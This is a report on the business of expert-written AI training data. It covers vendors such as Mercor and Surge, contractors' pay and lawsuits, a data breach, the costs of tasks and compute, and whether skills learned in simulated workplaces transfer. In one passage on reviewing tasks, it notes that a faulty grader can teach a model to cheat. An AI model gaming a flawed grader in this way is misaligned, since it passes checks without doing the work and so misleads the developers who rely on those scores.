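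The break was only partial. In September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive said it was working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Kourabi and Patel wrote four months later that Scale still had some contracts but served the leading developers much less than before. Developers could leave quickly because they all use several suppliers.

### How the large developers buy

Kourabi and Patel, relying partly on inference, describe different habits at the three largest Western buyers. Anthropic is often a new environment firm's first customer, and they believe it works with more than a dozen such firms, probably to create competition and push prices down. Managing so many suppliers is a burden, so Anthropic requires most of them to build on particular sandbox software.

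OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total. It is building its own team to recruit and manage experts, which would save the vendors' margin. It also has an internal platform, Feather, for the experts' work. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since its launch. Each research team at Google DeepMind chooses its own environments. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it has less need to buy copies of office software.

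### One contractor's route through the system

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, and most of them asked for pseudonyms. One worker, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the job. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor and a video interview with an AI called Melvin.

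An AI conducts Mercor's interviews, which last about 20 minutes and cover the applicant's résumé and skills. Some roles also require a written exercise using a rubric. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, and a pass can count towards several roles. These interviews cost little, so a vendor can recruit far more people than it needs. Mercor lists over 5 million experts in its network, but only about 30,000 work on its platform each week.

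A few weeks later Katya got an offer. She signed the contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, spending several hours on each task before sending it to other workers for review. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

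Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. This project involved rating chatbot conversations, and the tasks came in short bursts, so people rushed to claim them. A third project was like the first, but she also had to find prompts the model failed on, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor described the same pattern of rising demands and falling pay.

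Part of the cause is the way developers test data. A developer whose model is weak at chemistry orders a batch of tasks, then pauses the project to see whether training on them helps. The developer may then ask for slightly different tasks. If these take longer, the vendor's price no longer covers them, so the vendor cuts pay or sets tighter deadlines. The vendor may also learn, with little warning, that the developer has enough data or has chosen another supplier.

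These interruptions affect people very differently. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings as well as laid-off professionals and recent graduates. A radiologist with a hospital job can wait out a pause, but Katya had been counting on the first project to pay the deposit on a flat.

The pressure can also damage the data. After one retail expert's deadline fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she began asking chatbots for help, which vendors forbid.

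### Advertised and actual pay

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings. The median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour, and the typical range was $35 to $150. But the best-known figure is the $400 an hour that PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports for civil rights attorneys.

| Work | Hourly rate | Type of figure | Source and date |
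|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | Advertised | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Business professionals assessing slide decks | $110 | Advertised | AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |
| English language expert in Nigeria | $15–45 | Advertised | AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |
| Vietnamese voice work | $11 | Advertised | AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |
| Former bankers on OpenAI's Project Mercury | $150 | Paid | El Chmouri, 2025 |
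| Average across Mercor | $85 | Paid | Contrary Research, October 2025 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, then $16 | Paid | Dzieza, November 2025 |

The median advertised rate can overstate the median worker's pay, because an advertisement for one lawyer counts as much as one for thousands of video taggers. About 5,000 people worked on the Instagram project. Few contractors earn the top rates for long. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

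Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate further. Chris, a television producer, told Dzieza that he switched off the monitoring software while reading instructions, and kept working for free when he went over the target time, because he feared losing the job. A contractor who spent eight hours on a task but claimed only three and a half at $50 an hour would earn $175, or about $22 an hour.

### Checking Mercor's payroll

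Mercor says it pays experts $4 million a day. In July 2026 it also reported 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter. Together, the figures imply an hourly rate of

$$\frac{91\ \text{days}\times 4{,}000{,}000}{2{,}500{,}000\ \text{hours}}\approx 146\ \text{dollars}.$$

This calculation assumes that Mercor paid $4 million every day of the quarter, including weekends, and that all the money was for the hours it counted. Counting only the 65 weekdays would lower the rate to $104 an hour. The rate would also be lower if the money included bonuses or flat-rate tasks whose hours aren't in the total.

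The daily figure may also be too high for the spring. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor paid out more than $2 million a day. At the previous autumn's average of $85 an hour, 2.5 million hours over the quarter would cost about $2.3 million a day, which fits that report. Payments may therefore have grown during the quarter, in which case the average rate was well below $146.

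The hours average about 6.4 per person across the 30,000 people who work each week. This is a side job for the average contractor, but some, like Chris, have no other income.

### Lawsuits over employment

Vendors treat these workers as independent contractors, who don't get overtime, paid breaks or unemployment benefits. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that it controls them so closely that they are really employees. The first, filed in California in October 2025, also names OpenAI. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling.

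The monitoring supports the workers' argument. Software called Insightful recorded Chris's time to the second, and time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and catch people using AI. According to one lawsuit, a man accepted a project without knowing that it involved recording sexually explicit scripts, and risked losing access to work if he dropped it.

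In November 2025 Mercor closed the Instagram project early and invited its workers to a new project with the same tasks at $16 an hour, 24% less. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states but would let people already on the project continue. If a court decides that they were employees rather than contractors, Mercor could owe them back pay.

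Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her explanation accounts for the closures better than it accounts for the pay cut. Some contractors do well, including a playwright Dzieza spoke to who was making $10,000 a month.

Lawsuits can threaten a vendor's survival. Sama, a data-labelling firm that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, cited lawsuits when it went into liquidation in November 2026 (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

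### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor's systems through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach exposed personal data and possibly AI developers' training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. As with Scale, the developers were concerned that one supplier held information about several competitors.

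Contractors had given Mercor their identity documents, background checks and recorded interviews. Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, counted at least seven class actions by late April, one of which covered more than 40,000 people. Besides claims about the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared with clients data from its monitoring of contractors' computers and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims".

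The damage to Mercor's business seems to have been limited. Dina describes Meta as a lost customer, but Mercor's valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026.

### Who owns what an expert knows

Mercor's Brendan Foody argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. This argument is easiest to accept for general skills, such as linking a balance sheet to a cash flow statement. It is more doubtful when an analyst rebuilds a bank's internal template from memory, and it doesn't justify copying the bank's file.

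Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former employers, but Foody acknowledged in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that at Mercor's scale "there are things that happen". Some contractors still work at the kinds of firms whose work they are reproducing. Contractors also sign an agreement that assigns their intellectual property in the work, but they can't assign rights that belong to someone else, such as a bank's rights in its own workbook.

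Some companies have asked experts for existing work as well as knowledge. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake had asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs after removing confidential details. Removing names and figures may not be enough if the employer's secret is the structure of a financial model. Mercor's search for a start-up founder who could provide a production codebase is different, because a founder may have the authority to license the code. One of the 2026 lawsuits alleges that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes this and other claims.

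Secrecy rules also allow contractors to describe their work only in general terms, so they can't easily use their experience to get better pay elsewhere. Matthew McMullen, a data industry executive, told Dzieza that this silence gives AI developers "pricing power."

### Training a possible replacement

Several of Dzieza's interviewees had already lost work to AI. Chris drafted episodes for a television show until it began using ChatGPT instead, and a tutor lost his job to a chatbot. These interviews were with people who had turned to data work, so they can't show how common such losses are.

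Data work can disappear as models improve. One linguist had spent a year writing rubrics for prompts that a model got wrong. Late in 2025 his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most, because the model kept answering his new prompts correctly. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him.

Mercor (2025) argues that experts who teach a routine task to an agent can move on to more valuable work. Kourabi and Patel also expect AI mostly to assist software engineers and consultants, but to replace people in short, repetitive jobs such as call centre work. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, quotes Mary L. Gray, who wrote *Ghost Work*, as saying that technology researchers lack training in the social side of human behaviour. Experts may be unable to teach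 a job through a rubric if much of it depends on that social side. None of this shows that the experts who do the training will get the better jobs.

Refusing the work would do little to protect an individual expert. The vendor has other applicants, so the model would probably learn the task anyway and the expert would lose the fee. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, warns that companies can push down the price of a whole profession's knowledge by getting its members to undercut each other. He suggests union-like organisations that would control the data collectively. These would be hard to build because a vendor can recruit elsewhere if workers in one place organise, whereas Uber needs drivers in the city it serves.

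## What the data costs an AI developer

Expert pay is the largest part of a task's price. In the Sequoia Capital talk of August 2026, Mercor's Brendan Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours of a person's time at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on a Mercor financial document. At that ratio, the developer would pay

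$$\frac{1{,}500}{2/3} = \$2{,}250.$$

The other $750 has to cover Mercor's own staff and software as well as its profit.

Checking a task can cost as much as writing it. Human experts in the Kensho test of financial modelling took an average of 18.3 hours per task, so paying a second banker $150 an hour to solve one without seeing the first solution would add about $2,700.

Vendors also charge according to what the data is worth to the customer. Foody says Mercor starts with a customer's goal, such as leading a particular benchmark, then works out how many tasks that requires and a price for each. He guesses that Nvidia would pay $1 billion to have a leading open model.

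### Prices for tasks, applications and contracts

In January 2026, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 came up for especially complex software tasks, and one founder said that much was possible but rare. In August, Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000, and used $2,000 as his example for legal work in a simulated office. His range is probably wider because it covers everything Mercor sells, while the interviewees were describing typical prices. At $150 an hour, $200 buys 80 minutes of an expert's time, so the cheaper tasks must rely on lower-paid workers or a lot of automation.

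The software costs extra. A copy of a website sells for about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and vendors often hire overseas developers to build it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. The cost per task is modest because one copy can support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 application used for 500 tasks adds $600 to each, and a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100. Even 300 websites would cost OpenAI only about $6 million, and it can reuse them for later models.

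A researcher at one of the newer AI companies had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, while the founder of an environment start-up said contracts often reached seven figures a quarter. At $2,000 a task, a $400,000 contract would buy 200 tasks.

Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately. The higher price makes up for the other sales the vendor gives up. If the ten-hour task costs $2,250 as an exclusive, a shared copy might cost $500. The vendor would then need three buyers to recover the $1,500 it paid the expert, and four or five to match the exclusive price.

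Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers. The newer AI companies tend to buy these, because it makes little sense for ten of them to commission the same material. Customers that want an advantage over competitors commission their own, and Mercor assigns them separate teams. A few customers hire the experts by the hour and organise the work themselves, as the legal AI company Harvey did when it started with Mercor.

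### Compute for one task

A developer also pays for the computation used to train a model on each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated this cost at $2,400 per task. All three work at Mechanize, which sells environments.

They started with the length of a rollout. An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified ran to about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience newer training tasks already took about 100,000. Lengths had been growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. For the price, they took the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, on the grounds that a developer could sell the same computing time instead of training with it. One rollout then costs

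$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$7.50.$$

They assumed 64 rollouts per task in each training run, as DeepSeek had used for R1, and five uses of each task across research and production runs:

$$\$7.50 \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

This was a forecast for mid-2026. With the 100,000-token rollouts of August 2025, the same calculation gives $480.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. The other estimate's 320 rollouts (64 times 5) fall within that range, so the two differ mainly on the cost of each rollout. Greenblatt expected developers to train on many smaller tasks that need less reasoning, and thought customer prices could easily be three times the developer's computing costs. He accepted that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks.

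Changing those two assumptions accounts for most of the difference:

| Tokens per rollout | Price per million tokens | Cost per rollout | Cost of 320 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $15 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $2.50 | $800 |
| 100,000 | $15 | $1.50 | $480 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $160 |

One published run provides a rough check on these estimates. Foody reports that Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks using about $500,000 of compute, or $278 per task, compared with the $480 per task that Erdil and colleagues estimated for a single run. Foody doesn't give the number or length of the rollouts, so the result can't settle the disagreement. If Mercor made 64 attempts at each task, as Erdil and colleagues assumed, each attempt cost about $4.34, which is below their $7.50 but above Greenblatt's $1. If it made 300, each cost about $0.93, which is within Greenblatt's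 range.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil and colleagues used their estimate to argue that developers should buy expensive tasks. They wrote that buying more tasks on a fixed budget leaves less engineering effort for each, so each gives a less informative reward and covers a narrower range of work. They also argued that data and compute are complementary, meaning that a shortage of one wastes spending on the other, so a developer that spends $2,400 on compute for a task and only $100 on the task itself would waste compute. They predicted that within about a year leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected developers to turn from automatic generation and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work, and Mechanize would profit from that change.

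Reviewing tasks for faults before training can save more money than it costs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks are broken, the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro. If training uses $2,400 of compute per task, the broken ones waste $720,000. Reviewing all 1,000 tasks at $300 each would cost $300,000, for a net saving of $420,000 if the review found every fault. If compute cost only $160 per task, the broken ones would waste $48,000, which is less than the cost of the review. The developer might still want the review, because a faulty grader can teach a model to cheat.

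The developer can avoid some of this waste even without a review. If every attempt at a task fails in the first run, the developer can drop the task before using more compute on it in the next four runs. This won't catch a grader that accepts bad work, because its scores may look normal.

Whether more expensive data trains a model better is less clear. In the SWE-smith experiment, random edits to working code cost almost nothing and trained a small model about as well as reversals of real changes. He and colleagues found that new worlds were the best use of money only while each cost less than about $40. Both experiments used small models, which have more to learn from simple tasks than a leading model does. Still, a cheap task isn't necessarily a poor one, because it can be cheap when a program is good at making it.

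Nor does it follow from complementarity that a developer should spend similar amounts on data and compute. Let $D$ be the money spent on data, $C$ the money spent on compute, and suppose the improvement is proportional to $D^aC^b$. Spending nothing on either then gives no improvement at all, but the best way to divide a fixed budget is

$$\frac{D}{C}=\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the exponent $a$ for data is 0.1 and the exponent $b$ for compute is 0.9, the developer should spend one-ninth as much on data as on compute. Nobody has published these exponents for a leading model. The Ferrari comparison doesn't show how much to spend on data either, since even excellent tyres cost a small fraction of the car's price.

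Greenblatt expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning. He reasoned that an established industry sells compute in bulk, whereas a developer can't quickly multiply its spending on environments and still get good ones. The founders in Barber and Denain's interviews describe the same difficulty. One said that finding experts isn't hard but managing them and controlling quality is, and another said this was what limited the company's revenue.

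Erdil and colleagues' prediction about prices came partly true. They expected a task to cost a few thousand dollars, and by August 2026 some customers were paying Mercor $2,000 for a legal task. But ten hours of a lawyer's time is enough to explain that price, whether or not cheaper tasks waste compute. Cursor and Xiaomi also still rely on automatic generation.

### Two budgets

Expert data can be expensive for a small project. Mercor's run used 1,800 tasks, which at $2,000 each would cost $3.6 million, about seven times the $500,000 spent on compute. Mercor already owned the tasks, so no customer paid this. A company that bought shared copies at a fifth to a quarter of the price would pay $720,000 to $900,000, still more than the compute cost. The run raised the model's score on corporate law tasks from 4.7% to 26.6%.

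Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run was larger, at about $2.6 million of compute, and used 1,568 tasks in every step. At $2,000 each, the tasks for a single step would have cost $3.1 million, more than the compute for the whole run. A developer with that budget can't buy most of its tasks at that price, which helps explain why Xiaomi is interested in generating them.

For the largest buyers, Foody says some leading developers might order 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one of them would spend

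$$50{,}000 \times \$2{,}000 \times 12 = \$1.2\text{ billion a year.}$$

That combination comes to $100 million a month, but Mercor's revenue from all its customers averaged only $102 million a month in the first half of 2026. Most large orders must therefore be smaller, cheaper per task, or both.

Even $1.2 billion is a small part of a leading developer's costs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. The data would cost about 3% of that annual amount.

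The price of a task doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it, but the cost of compute does. A leading developer spends more on compute per task because it has a larger model, runs it for longer, and uses each task in more runs. It also pays for pretraining, failed experiments and answering customers' questions. A small company that adapts an open model gets the pretraining free and may train only once.

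Most of the $40 billion pays for things other than training on purchased tasks. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, compute for 600,000 tasks a year would cost $1.44 billion, about the same as the $1.2 billion for the data. At the $278 per task in Mercor's run, it would cost only $167 million. Data may therefore be a small part of the company's total spending and still cost as much as the reinforcement learning that uses it.

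### Total spending

No major developer publishes what it spends on expert data, so most confirmed figures are for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

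The vendors' revenue figures come from press reports and analysts' estimates. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the document described by 茄子. AI developers paid about 91% of the $614 million, or $559 million. By June, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that Surge AI's annualized revenue was close to $1 billion. They put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, before most of its large customers cut back.

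The best-known figure for a developer's spending is weaker evidence than these. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but nobody has confirmed that it spent that much.

Projections are even less certain. Mercor told investors it expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was expected to cost about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure, but that forecast was made before the year began. OpenAI then raised its long-term projection for compute by more than 40% between February and July, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

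By any of these figures, data costs far less than compute. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on data in a year, or $500 million per half-year, that would be under 6% of its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. Mercor's June revenue rate and the estimate for Surge add up to about $3 billion a year from all their customers, including some in China, compared with close to $40 billion a year for compute at Anthropic alone. Data spending would be a larger percentage of training compute, but Anthropic's filing doesn't separate training from the cost of serving customers.

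### What raises and lowers the cost

Tasks become less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a task it usually passes. A $2,000 task costs $400 a run if it lasts for five runs, but $2,000 if the model masters it in the first. The replacement is also harder to write. The linguist whose output fell from three or four rubrics a week to at most one was working on the same kind of task throughout. If his weekly pay stayed the same, the cost of each rubric at least tripled.

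Longer tasks raise the price more directly. If an expert has to complete a 100-hour task once to show that it is possible, the expert's pay is $15,000 at $150 an hour, and the developer's price is $22,500 at Mercor's ratio. A 1,000-hour task would cost the developer $225,000, so a $400,000 contract would buy only one. Foody says some of Mercor's tasks already take people up to a month. A month of full-time work at $150 an hour would cost about $24,000, well above his top price of $10,000, which suggests that Mercor doesn't always pay someone at that rate to do the whole task.

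Reuse lowers the cost, especially for software. A developer can put new tasks in an existing copy of Slack and train later models on records of earlier runs. Buyers can also pay less if they let the seller sell the same data to their competitors.

AI models also do more of the work of producing the data. Foody says experts are much more efficient when an AI assistant helps them examine a failed attempt and write the rubric. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, and Foody writes that this spending pays for itself. The comparison excludes contractors' pay, and he doesn't say how much cheaper a task has become.

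Competition among data vendors is increasing, and Anthropic probably adds to it by buying from many small ones. Kourabi and Patel point out that a busy market also attracts investors, who then subsidise the work. Snorkel AI, for example, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026). Chinese investors are also backing vendors that aim to undercut Western ones. One of these vendors reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

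Developers may not receive all of the savings. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it forecasts 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At 56%, a task with $1,500 of expert pay would sell for about $3,400. If the price stayed at $2,250, only $990 would be left for the expert. Mercor expects the increase to come from its growing size and a larger share of sales to ordinary companies. A large developer can avoid paying the margin by recruiting experts itself, as OpenAI is doing, but then it has to manage them and check their work.

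## Whether skills learned in one environment carry over to others

A developer that pays for a simulated bank wants the model to learn to work at any bank rather than memorise the simulated bank's folders. If the model also got better at insurance or medicine, the developer could buy fewer simulated insurers and hospitals. The cost of extending this kind of training to other professions therefore depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ in kind from those in training.

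Some tests of whether skills carry over are much more demanding than others. The easiest gives the trained model new tasks in the environment where it practised, such as another valuation of the same fictional manufacturer. A model that has only learned where that company keeps its files will improve on these tasks but not on tasks at other companies. A harder test keeps the work the same but changes the tools, for instance by replacing the spreadsheet program with a command line. Another organisation's benchmark of similar work is harder still, because the tasks, tools and grading are all unfamiliar. The most demanding test uses work from a profession that the training didn't cover.

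### New tasks in the same environment

Surge AI's Corecraft is a simulated online PC parts shop where the agent works in customer support. The agent might have to check whether the parts in an order are compatible, recommend a replacement and recalculate the total. Mehta and colleagues randomly split the shop's tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt was the share of expert-written criteria it met. After one pass through the training tasks, the model fully solved 36.76% of the test tasks, up from 25.37%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.49% on the same test.

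The study gives no error bars for this result. If each figure came from a single attempt at each of the 150 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2537\times0.7463}{150}+\frac{0.3676\times0.6324}{150}}=0.053,$$

or 5.3 percentage points, and the 95% range for the gain would run from about 1 to 22 points. The true error is probably smaller. Both versions of the model attempted the same tasks, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 150, which suggests that the researchers averaged several attempts. The model very likely did improve, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

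Mercor's training runs used a stricter version of this test, with new simulated companies ("worlds") as well as new tasks. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the start-up Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks set in 50 worlds, then tested it on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, which cover the same three professions (banking, consulting and law) in other worlds. The model's overall Pass@1 score nearly doubled from 3.8%, and its score on law tasks tripled, but it still failed more than 92% of all the test tasks.

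A month later Applied Compute trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The resulting model, AC-Small, took first place in corporate law with 26.6%, according to *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). According to a footnote, the original model ran in a different, more elaborate harness. More elaborate harnesses often improve scores, so the comparison may understate the gain. But repairs and added help in the harness later raised another model's average reward by about six points without any training, so changing the harness can have a large effect on scores.

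The September run gives the best evidence in the series. Mercor and the SkyRL team trained Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on 1,928 tasks, and its score rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks out of 480. Scores varied by one to three points when the team repeated a test, so chance can't explain the gain. The team released the model's weights and the training code, so anyone can test the result, but repeating the training would require Mercor's tasks. In a separate project with Trajectory Labs, Mercor (2026) reported that GPT-OSS-120B rose from 5% to 25% on the benchmark.

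Researchers who don't sell data also find large gains at this level. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

### The same work with different tools

A model in training also learns patterns specific to its harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that come to depend on the order in which one harness presents earlier steps, and do worse when the layout changes. KAT-Coder's developers train in several harnesses to prevent this. Xiaomi does the same for *MiMo-V2.6*. It uses small harnesses with interchangeable parts because commercial ones add so many instructions and safeguards that they are poorly suited to training.

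Mercor tested its September models in a different harness from the one used in training. In training, the models had separate tools for documents, email and chat. The test replaced these with OpenCode, a programming harness that offers only a command line and basic file operations. Most of the improvement on APEX-Agents remained. A smaller model from the same project, with 35 billion weights, kept more of its improvement than the large one did. During training, the smaller model had increasingly written code to do its work, while the large model had kept using the office tools, so the change probably disrupted the smaller model less.

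Experiments with coding agents are less encouraging. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, models trained with reinforcement learning in several harnesses did not do significantly better in an unseen harness than a model that had only imitated worked solutions. Changing the harness also affected scores far more than the reinforcement learning did. *Harness-S* (2026) reports a better result for a model with 4 billion weights. It kept its lead over models trained by other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses it hadn't trained in, although it scored lower there than in its own harness. A bank that uses unusual software should therefore test a model in that software, even if the model has trained on banking tasks.

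### Other benchmarks of similar work

Both vendors tested their models on outside benchmarks. Mehta and colleagues report the Surge results, and Robinson (2026) reports the AC-Small results in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*.

| Benchmark | Surge's GLM 4.6 | Mercor's AC-Small |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel: making several function calls at once | 91.0% → 95.5% | – |
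| τ²-Bench Retail: customer service at another shop | 68.7% → 76.1% | – |
| Toolathlon: long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% → 25.6% | 26.5% → 34.6% |
| APEX: professional questions with the files supplied | – | 52.5% → 58.2% |
| GDPval: work from 44 occupations | – | 55.0% → 62.7% |

The retail benchmark resembles what Surge's model had practised, so the model's improvement there shows that customer support skills carried over to another shop. Toolathlon is more informative because its 108 tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers, which have little to do with PC parts. Surge ran each version of the model three times. The trained version solved 19 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 for the original, so it had become more reliable as well as more capable.

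The two vendors' gains on Toolathlon were also similar, at 6.8 and 8.0 points, although one model was trained on customer support and the other on law, banking and consulting. This suggests that both models learned to use tools better, since knowledge of such different professions would be unlikely to produce similar gains.

Records of AC-Small's work support this. It ran code in 98% of its attempts at APEX-Agents tasks, up from 19% for the original model, which often failed to open the right documents or kept repeating a broken tool call. AC-Small needed an average of 43 steps, down from 72. Surge's model instead took more turns on Toolathlon, up from 27.9 to 33.2, apparently because it checked more of its work. Better decisions about which tool to use next could explain both results, but neither longer nor shorter attempts could.

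Tool skills seem to carry over between office work and coding too. Mercor's September models improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, despite training only on office tasks. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B only on software tasks, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%. The model also improved on benchmarks of web research and website use. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two difficult tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, did not change significantly for AC-Small or the September models. Training doesn't seem to have damaged these abilities, but it also seems to have changed how the models work more than what they know.

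Academic experiments in simpler environments find much less transfer. Xi and colleagues trained models separately in five environments, including WebShop, BabyAI (a small grid world) and a web search task. On average, training raised the 7-billion-weight model's score by 41 points in the environment where it practised and by 3.4 points in the other four, though the effects varied widely. The model's WebShop score, 28.6% before training, rose to 47.1% after training on search, because the model had learned to write better queries. It fell to 10.3% after training on BabyAI, because the model had come to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step.

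In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that gains in one environment usually came with losses elsewhere. After they trained a model with 8 billion weights on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, its WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. When they added irrelevant details to the puzzle during training, the score fell only to 24.8%, perhaps because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered.

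These models were far smaller than the vendors' models, and each was trained in one narrow setting with its own commands. A simulated company with nine applications may teach broader habits. Xi and colleagues also got consistently strong results by training on a mixture of all five environments. The vendors' experiments differ from the academic ones in both model size and variety of tasks, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

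### A different profession

AC-Small trained on law, consulting and corporate finance, but Robinson says its strongest result on APEX was in medicine. It scored 64.8% there, behind only three entries, all Claude models. It also improved in law, changed less in consulting and got slightly worse in finance, though that drop was within the margin of error.

If the four fields count equally, an average gain of 5.7 points means that their changes add up to 22.8. Finance fell, so the other three rose by more than 22.8 points in total. If medicine gained the most, it rose by more than 7.6 points, and the original model scored about 57% or less on it.

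The improvement seems to come from greater thoroughness. In Robinson's example, both models chose the right kinds of medical test, but the original model left out some of the veins to scan and recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies. AC-Small included those details and met every criterion. The training didn't cover medicine, so the original model may well have been able to provide these details too.

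APEX's scoring also favors thorough answers. Its medical rubrics have far more criteria than its banking ones, so a fuller answer has more chances to earn points. On APEX-Agents, AC-Small's final answers were about three times as long as the original model's, partly because the original often wrote only that it couldn't find the files. A doctor may value the extra detail, but a test that limited answer length would show how much of the gain depends on it.

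GDPval covers far more occupations, and AC-Small's share of wins and ties against human professionals rose by 7.7 points in a single run. Robinson explains this gain through the results on Toolathlon and APEX and does not compare occupations. If scores on nurses' and engineers' tasks rose as much as scores on lawyers' tasks, the training taught something general, whereas a gain confined to legal and financial work would point to skill in those fields.

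The main evidence against transfer comes from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a University of Illinois study that compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in others. One model trained on finance fell from 64.2% to 48.4% at checking statements against tables, and also did worse on law and medicine.

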